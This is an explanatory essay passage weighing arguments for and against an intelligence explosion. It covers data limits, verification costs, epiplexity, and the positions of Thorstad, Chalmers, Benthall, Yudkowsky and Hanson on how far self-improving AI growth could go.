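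The progress of OpenAI's models suggests that such training can replace a good deal of new text. In *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, Zvi Mowshowitz notes that the pretraining loss reported in OpenAI's *Perplexity and Intelligence* hardly changed between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, which came almost three years later. He concludes that nearly all of the company's progress in that period came from later training and the shift to reasoning models. Ord suspects that the way OpenAI measured the loss distorts the curve, but Mowshowitz doubts this. The models became much more capable in those years, but verified answers were only one part of their later training.

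OpenAI attributes the much faster improvement in 2026 mostly to long-term research and investment in computing power, and does not report how much new text it used. Gains from the first stage of training had therefore not ended, but the test consists of code, so the improvement is little evidence about other kinds of writing.

### Why the inequality does not forbid this

The data-processing inequality applies only if the model's training text is its sole source of information about the world. A laboratory test provides another source because its result comes directly from the world. If the person summarising the diary can also look at a thermometer, the summary can contain facts that the diary lacks.

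Mathematics needs a different explanation because a proof checker adds no observations of the world. The number 8,051 determines its prime factors, 83 and 97, so anyone who has the number already has the factors in the theorem's sense. Finding them still takes work, which may be more than anyone can do for a number with thousands of digits. The theorem ignores this work because it assumes an observer with unlimited computing power.

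Finzi, Qiu and colleagues (2026), in *From Entropy to Epiplexity*, propose a measure of how much an observer with limited computing power can learn from data. They divide the data into patterns the observer can learn and a remainder that looks random to it. They call the amount of learnable pattern *epiplexity*, and define it as the information in the model that gives the shortest description of the data within a given limit on computation. Measuring how much a network's prediction errors fall as it trains on the data gives a rough estimate.

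By this measure, computation can create information. One of their examples is the Game of Life, in which a few short rules determine how cells on a grid switch on and off. Running the rules produces moving shapes that collide in regular ways. An observer with unlimited computing power could simulate every cell and wouldn't need to know about the shapes, but one with less power predicts the grid better by learning how the shapes behave. Similarly, AlphaZero's strategies follow from the rules of chess, but nobody can work them out just by reading the rules.

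Finzi and colleagues warn that the measure does not indicate whether the patterns are useful for any particular task. Computation alone also cannot supply facts that the existing data and rules do not imply. A model could derive a lot of mathematics from axioms, but it could not derive the boiling point of a new compound if no known theory predicts it. The inequality still applies in full to such facts, and someone has to find them by experiment.

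### Where checking is slow or costly

How much data a model can make for itself therefore depends on the time and resources needed to find out whether each attempt worked. If checking a proof takes one second, checking 100 takes less than two minutes. If the task is a six-month project that succeeds once in 100 tries, 100 attempts would take 50 years one after another, or require running 100 projects at once. A single result at the end also doesn't show which of thousands of decisions caused a failure.

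Chan and colleagues expect advances in biology to depend more on slow, noisy or expensive feedback. They consider AI research easier in this respect because agents can quickly test a change and observe the result. This is most true of experiments that need few chips.

Readers can judge a story in minutes, but their tastes differ, so a model trained on their verdicts learns to please those particular readers. Yi and colleagues cite work showing that repeatedly selecting a model's output by the same preferences makes it less and less varied, even as its scores rise.

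*MetaRSI / RSI2* (2026) lists 55 self-improvement loops and ranks their fields on a five-step scale by how hard results are to check. Fields on the three easiest steps contain 53 of the loops, and eight fields have no loops. The paper concludes that verification, not ability, determines where self-improvement is possible. The count supports this only weakly, because researchers naturally build their first loops where results are easy to check, and it does not show that loops in the other fields would fail.

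This difference between fields could make progress uneven. Cunningham and colleagues distinguish *narrow* capabilities, such as performance on AI research benchmarks, from *broad* ones, which cover economically valuable work in general. Models learned something about almost every subject from human text, but a proof checker can train them only on proofs. If careful reasoning learned from proofs also helps with law or medicine, checkable problems could replace much of the missing text. If it doesn't, acceleration could stay limited to AI software, because the software loop requires only narrow capabilities.

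### Data from use

People who use AI systems supply some of the missing judgments about whether the output is good. A programmer who keeps one suggestion and deletes another has judged both, and a lawyer who corrects a draft has provided a better version. Farboodi, Koh and Xia (2025) study the resulting feedback loop, in which use generates data, data improve the model, and a better model attracts more use. Unlike a proof checker, this loop covers any kind of work people do with AI.

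This loop is probably too weak to accelerate by itself. Suppose that models which are 1% more capable attract 1% more use, that use produces data in proportion, and that 1% more data makes models 0.2% more capable. The amount of data then follows the growth law with p = 0.2, so it grows only slightly faster than linearly. Feedback from use also arrives at human speed, so a verdict on a six-month project takes six months. The loop could still add to the strength of the other loops.

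How much these sources matter depends on how much past progress came from data. Millidge claims that most algorithmic progress did, with companies improving their models mainly by finding, filtering and generating better training material. If so, estimates of the return to research partly reflect a growing supply of data, just as they may partly reflect a growing supply of chips. A software loop would then have to produce that data itself to keep up its pace.

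Cunningham and colleagues also cite the opposite argument, that most algorithmic progress acts like an increase in the amount of data. If so, better algorithms would relieve a data shortage. A company could compare the two explanations by training an old model design on its newest data and its newest design on the old data.

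## Two arguments tested: that runaway growth must stop early, and that knowledge removes every limit

Data, chips, time and energy limit AI research in different ways, and the evidence about each is incomplete. Some people therefore prefer a general argument that holds whatever the details are. Sceptics argue that runaway growth always runs short of something, while optimists argue that knowledge can overcome any shortage.

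### Why a limit need not be near

The sceptical argument has four steps:

1. Every feedback process needs inputs.
2. Every input is finite.
3. So every feedback process eventually stops.
4. So self-improving AI will stop soon, or at a modest level.

Step 2 is doubtful for ideas, since using an idea does not consume it. But AI also needs matter and energy, which are finite in any region it can reach, so step 3 is reasonable. Step 4 follows from step 3 only with the further premise that the limit is close to AI's current level. Physics alone does not make the limit that close, since computing power could double about 56 more times even with conventional chips.

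In *The AI Explosion Might Never Happen*, Steve Newman, who heads the Golden Gate Institute for AI, argues that since the Earth still exists in its current form, no recursive process in its history has ever "spiraled completely out of control". Teachers train other teachers, but teaching skill has not run away. Faster chips run chip-design software faster, yet chips have not improved uncontrollably.

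This record is weaker evidence than it looks, because if some process had destroyed the planet, nobody would be here to count it. Some processes also changed the Earth enormously before they reached a limit, as photosynthetic microbes did when they filled the air with oxygen. Newman allows that AI could be the first exception.

He also gives reasons to expect a low limit. Suppose a company that spends $10 million a year making widgets pays $5 million for a process that is 3% more efficient. It saves $300,000 a year, so the research takes over 16 years to pay for itself and cannot fund a growing loop. The result depends heavily on scale, though. A company that spends $100 million a year would recover the same $5 million in 20 months.

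When GPT-4 was among the newest models, Newman expected generative AI to level off well short of superhuman ability and stay there until researchers found ways to add memory and iterative exploration. Today's agents already try something, check the result and try again. This is consistent with his view that progress might consist of a series of S-curves, and it shows how hard it is to tell whether progress is ending or only one curve is.

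He suggested several signs to watch, and the current evidence from them is mixed. Progress that depends on exponentially growing investment would count against a takeoff, and investment is still growing exponentially. A takeoff would also require AI to take on higher-level research, and Anthropic's figures for Claude suggest that this has begun.

*Exponential AI takeoff is a myth*, an essay by a writer with a doctorate in computational neuroscience, grants that the important question is when AI's growth flattens. It places that point at the level of human knowledge, give or take a factor of ten. AI would then resemble a very intelligent person who could remember everything people know. The essay bases this estimate on the slowing of Moore's law, the shortage of new text, the slowness of real-world experiments, and the unpredictability of complex systems such as the weather.

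Unpredictability is a real limit, but improving chips and algorithms does not require long-range predictions of systems like the weather. In 2026, AI solved mathematical problems that people had worked on for decades, which is hard to reconcile with a limit near existing human knowledge. The argument about experiments is stronger, especially for medicine and biology.

One commenter on the essay agrees that growth will follow an S-curve but expects it to level off far above human ability. The commenter argues that better learning methods must exist, because neurons fire at most about 100 times a second and people learn from much less data than language models do. The essayist replies that evolution may have "pre-programmed" the brain, in which case human learning relies on more than one lifetime of data. The human brain is at least evidence that current AI methods are not close to the ceiling,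 though neither writer can say where that ceiling is.

### Thorstad's burden of proof

In *Against the singularity hypothesis*, the philosopher David Thorstad argues that people who predict an intelligence explosion have to show that any limit on the growth of intelligence is far away, and that they have not done so. He does not claim to know where that limit is.

Thorstad disputes the claim that the general intelligence of self-improving AI will accelerate until it is orders of magnitude above the average human's. In a model by the philosopher Nick Bostrom, for instance, intelligence doubles in 7.5 months, grows a thousandfold within 17.9 months and becomes infinite at 18. Thorstad considers such claims extraordinary and asks for correspondingly strong evidence. He adds that ideas get harder to find, that one slow component can hold up a whole system, and that physical constraints eventually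 slow any technology.

Thorstad's remaining reason is that ability seems to grow much more slowly than computing power. He cites a study by Neil Thompson and colleagues in which exponential increases in computing power brought only linear gains in chess, Go, protein folding, weather prediction and oil reservoir modelling. The number of transistors on the best chips rose about 33-million-fold between 1972 and 2022, but few people would say computers became 33 million times as intelligent.

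Whether progress in chess looks linear or exponential depends on the scale. Chess ratings are logarithmic, so linear gains in rating are exponential gains in the odds of beating a fixed opponent. Thorstad invites those who disagree with him to supply a better measure of intelligence, and the odds of winning would be one for chess. But nobody knows which scale matters for designing AI, so the chess record supports neither side very well.

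In response to Harris's *Summary* (2024) of the paper, Jaime Sevilla of Epoch AI objected that standard growth models predict faster-than-exponential growth even with strongly diminishing returns, provided AI can do most useful work and the economy can turn its output into more AI workers. Thorstad replied that he had never called diminishing returns decisive, since anyone can offset them by assuming stronger growth elsewhere. He wanted a strong argument for that assumption.

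That demand is fair, but claims that predict less growth need less evidence. Thorstad accepts that diminishing returns may not seriously threaten research that goes only "a hop, skip or a jump beyond current knowledge". His case is therefore strong against Bostrom's curve but much weaker against, say, a tenfold speed-up that lasts a few years.

### Why solving each shortage is not enough

The optimistic argument also has four steps:

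1. Using knowledge does not consume it.
2. Knowledge turns useless things into resources.
3. So no particular shortage is final.
4. So growth can continue without limit.

Julian Simon, the economist who won the bet on metal prices, made the economic case in *The Ultimate Resource* (1981), whose title refers to human ingenuity. When copper becomes scarce, its price rises, which gives people a reason to find more, recycle it or replace it. People want copper for what it does, such as carrying a telephone call, and glass fibre can do that too. Simon thought that shortages usually leave people better off in the end, because the solutions remain after the shortage ends.

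In *The Beginning of Infinity* (2011), the physicist David Deutsch argues that only a lack of knowledge can prevent people from achieving anything the laws of nature allow. He recalls a prediction from the 1970s that colour television had no future because its picture tubes needed europium, a rare metal, to produce red. Manufacturers have since replaced those tubes with other kinds of screen.

Even if step 3 is true, step 4 does not follow. Suppose output starts at 1 and each new discovery overcomes a shortage. The first discovery adds 0.5, and each later one adds half as much as the one before. Output never reaches 2, even though no shortage is permanent.

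Step 3 itself fails for an input that has no substitute. All known life needs phosphorus, and no other element can replace it in DNA. Knowledge can help farmers waste less phosphorus and recover it from sewage, but a given amount supports only so much plant and animal life. Deutsch could answer that physics allows people to make phosphorus from other elements. But that takes a great deal of energy, and the conservation of energy is a law that no discovery can get around. His principle therefore implies that knowledge cannot remove some shortages, though they may be very distant.

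Simon sometimes ignored even distant limits. In 1995 he wrote that existing technology could support an ever-growing population for the next seven billion years. A population growing 1% a year would outnumber the atoms in the observable universe after about 16,000 years.

A discovery can also come too late. In 1845 a disease called late blight began to destroy Ireland's potatoes. About a million people died in the famine that followed, and the island's population is still smaller than it was in 1841. Around 1885, four decades after the famine began, people learned that a copper spray controls the disease. Government policy made the famine far worse, but an effective spray in 1845 would have saved much of the crop.

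Deutsch accepts that societies can fail to find a solution in time. His principle concerns what people can eventually achieve and doesn't specify how fast they will make discoveries. But continued growth requires discoveries to come quickly. If use of a resource rises by 10% a year, doubling the supply makes it last only about seven years longer, so new discoveries have to keep doubling it about every seven years.

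Both problems could affect AI research. If nothing can replace large experiments, as one of Whitfill and Wu's estimates implies, better ideas alone cannot keep research accelerating on a fixed set of chips. More chips would help, but the acceleration may end before new chip factories can be built.

### Chalmers's obstacles

Chalmers's argument requires growth to continue only until AI is "far beyond" the human level, by which he means at least as far above the most intelligent person as that person is above a mouse. If this required a hundredfold increase in intelligence and each generation were 10% more intelligent than the last, 49 generations would be enough. His claim that intelligence brings a proportionate ability to design intelligent systems has to hold only over that range. He also allows centuries for human-level AI to arrive and decades for each later stage, so his conclusion is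 much less dramatic than Bostrom's curve.

He lists the ways the process could fail.

| Obstacle | Chalmers's answer |
|---|---|
| Human intelligence is already near the maximum | It would be surprising if evolution had recently come close to the maximum |
| People cannot build anything more intelligent than themselves | They can probably emulate a brain and then improve on it |
| Each gain leads to a smaller one | Small differences in design ability seem to produce large differences in the resulting designs |
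| Better design ability does not bring other useful abilities | A better designer could still build systems that have those abilities |
| A disaster or a shortage stops the process | He cannot rule out a disaster, but foreseeable energy should last for many generations of AI, which would probably find more |
| People or AI systems decide to stop, or someone prevents them from continuing | This is the most likely obstacle, but far from certain |

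Chalmers concedes that most feedback loops in nature end because energy or some other resource runs short. His answer about energy is reasonable for the range of growth his argument needs, but it doesn't cover chips or experiments, which he doesn't discuss separately and which may run short much sooner.

He considers diminishing returns perhaps the most serious obstacle within the technology itself, but his answer is weak. He compares Alan Turing, who helped invent the computer, with an average person, who would have invented nothing of the kind. Thorstad objects that this is a single case from the beginning of computing, when the easy discoveries were still available. Many of Turing's contemporaries may also have been more intelligent than he was, yet unable to design a computer.

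In a later reply to his critics, Chalmers reports a parody of Good's argument by a teacher in one of his audiences. A "superteacher" could teach people to be even better teachers, who could train better ones still, so there would "unquestionably" be a teaching explosion. The parody has the same form as Good's argument, but almost nobody believes its conclusion. Chalmers suggests that a teacher who is 10% better may not produce pupils who teach 10% better, partly because the human brain limits what they can learn. That limit need not apply to AI, because its designers can change the system that does the learning. Still, the parody shows that Good's argument can't rest on its form alone and needs evidence about how much each improvement contributes to the next.

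Chalmers also gives a reply that doesn't depend on further gains in intelligence. The Manhattan Project's hundreds of gifted scientists worked for five years to build the first atomic bombs. He argues that a system that could achieve as much in one second would be far beyond us, even if it were no more intelligent than they were. The argument works best for tasks that consist mainly of thinking, since the project also had to build factories and separate uranium.

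### How much harder improvement gets

Benthall (2015), in *Don't Fear the Reaper*, makes diminishing returns precise. He starts from Bostrom's equation

dI/dt = O/R

where I is intelligence, O is the effort spent on improving it, and R is "recalcitrance", or how strongly the system resists improvement. If O grows in proportion to I and R stays constant, intelligence grows exponentially. But if R also grows in proportion to I, the two cancel out, and intelligence grows by a fixed amount each year.

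The outcome depends on how steeply R rises with I. If O is proportional to I and R is proportional to I^q, the growth exponent is p = 1 − q. Benthall's case has q = 1, which makes p zero and growth linear. In Jones's equation with λ = 1, this case corresponds to a return to research of 0.5, the bottom of Forethought's range of 0.5 to 2 for software on fixed chips. So linear growth is possible, but the estimates do not make it the most likely outcome.

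Benthall also argues that R must become very large for prediction, which he considers an essential part of intelligence. A system can make its calculations more accurate only until they are exact, and faster only until they reach the limit of its hardware. It cannot use reasoning alone to improve its prior, the assumptions it holds before seeing any data. Better data would improve its predictions with no known limit, but the system has to get that data from the outside world.

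Except for the one on the prior, these limits have the same gap as the S-curve argument. A perfect calculation is a ceiling, but Benthall does not estimate how far current systems are from it. The limit on the prior is less strict in practice, because developers can compare many model designs on real tasks and keep the one that learns best. Benthall calls his case "not a decisive argument" and leaves open how hard it is to get more data and hardware. He concludes only that an AI system cannot grow explosively by rewriting itself in isolation, and few current forecasts assume that it would.

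### Yudkowsky's returns and Hanson's economy

Yudkowsky expects high returns when AI works to improve its own abilities, something people have never been able to do with their brains. He compares human engineers with natural selection, which is extremely slow. A mutation that gives a 3% advantage takes about 768 generations to spread through a population of 100,000, while a programmer can design a mechanism with hundreds of working parts in a day. So changing what does the designing can greatly change the pace of progress.

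Yudkowsky therefore distrusts forecasts that extend a historical trend past such a change. He once asked the inventor Ray Kurzweil why chips should keep improving at the usual pace after computers had a billion times the computing power of a brain. Human engineers had set that pace, he reasoned, so faster engineers should change it. Kurzweil suggested that the problems might get harder at the same rate as the engineers got better. Yudkowsky saw no reason why the two rates should match, and without a reason, the old pace is an arbitrary guess. But his argument cannot establish that the engineers would improve faster than the problems got harder.

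Robin Hanson's main objection concerns who would benefit. In his collected exchange with Yudkowsky, he describes "storms" in which tools help improve other tools. These storms usually end quickly, and no more than three in human history have substantially changed the growth rate of the world economy. He then imagines a company that keeps its improving tools to itself until it can take over most industries, and asks why anyone would believe its business plan.

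Hanson's best example is Douglas Engelbart, who set out in 1962 to build computer tools that would help his team build better ones. In 1968 the team showed the public the computer mouse, hypertext and video conferencing. Yet Engelbart lost most of his funding in the early 1970s, and his team never became radically productive. Hanson argues that good tools need thousands of small insights, which usually come from a large community of builders and users. Yudkowsky answers that the important factor is how quickly the output of a process feeds back into the process, and that Engelbart's tools helped engineers without changing their brains.

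Hanson gives a longer list of objections in *The Age of Em*, in a passage that Muehlhauser (2016) reproduces in *Hanson on intelligence explosion, from Age of Em*. He compares the idea of one small team overtaking the whole world to a comic-book plot. He gives 15 reasons to doubt it, including that the overall design of AI systems has mattered only modestly in 60 years of research, that better hardware seems to drive progress in algorithms, and that most research does not come from a few geniuses.

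Later evidence on language models fits only part of this. Gundlach and colleagues studied the switch to the transformer, which shows that design can matter a great deal. But the full benefit came only in very large training runs, which supports Hanson's point about hardware. A small team without many chips would have gained little from the switch.

Hanson's objections are compatible with fast growth. Yudkowsky notes that Hanson predicted the world economy would double in somewhere between a month and a year once computers can run emulated human brains. Doubling every month would multiply output about 4,000-fold in a year. Their disagreement is therefore largely about whether one project would pull ahead of everyone else. An economy in which thousands of firms share the improvements could still accelerate, and it would need energy, chips and data just as a single project would.

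### Which past cases are comparable?

These writers rely on different precedents. Newman counts every feedback loop in the Earth's history, and Thorstad points to the slowdown in population growth. The description of Hanson and Hanania's podcast episode *Waiting for the Betterness Explosion* (2023) adds firms, which Hanson regards as a kind of superintelligence that improves only slowly. Yudkowsky cites the appearance of human brains. He calls trading such precedents "reference class tennis" and argues against treating AI's growth curve as a random draw from past ones. He reasons that each past curve had its own causes, so a good model should explain why they differed.

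One relevant difference is whether success produced more improvers, or better ones.

| Past case | Effect on whoever or whatever made the improvements | Why growth slowed or stopped |
|---|---|---|
| Epidemics and nuclear chain reactions | None, since nothing in the models improves | Too few people left to infect, or the core flew apart |
| Firms that reinvest their profits | More researchers, of much the same ability | Returns fell and markets filled up |
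| Engelbart's tools | Somewhat better-equipped engineers | Funding ended, and many small insights were missing |
| Population and invention | More inventors, with the same brains | Richer families had fewer children |

By this test, population and invention are the closest match to AI research. Sevilla says growth accelerated for most of human history, whereas Thorstad sees a series of separate periods, each with its own steady rate. Kremer's population estimates fit Sevilla's description better.

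The comparison still leaves out a lot. A company can copy its AI researchers, or replace them with better ones, far faster than people can raise and train new inventors. But AI researchers need chips from some of the most complicated factories ever built, while people needed mainly food to multiply. Even if the two cases matched perfectly, one past case is too few to estimate a probability.
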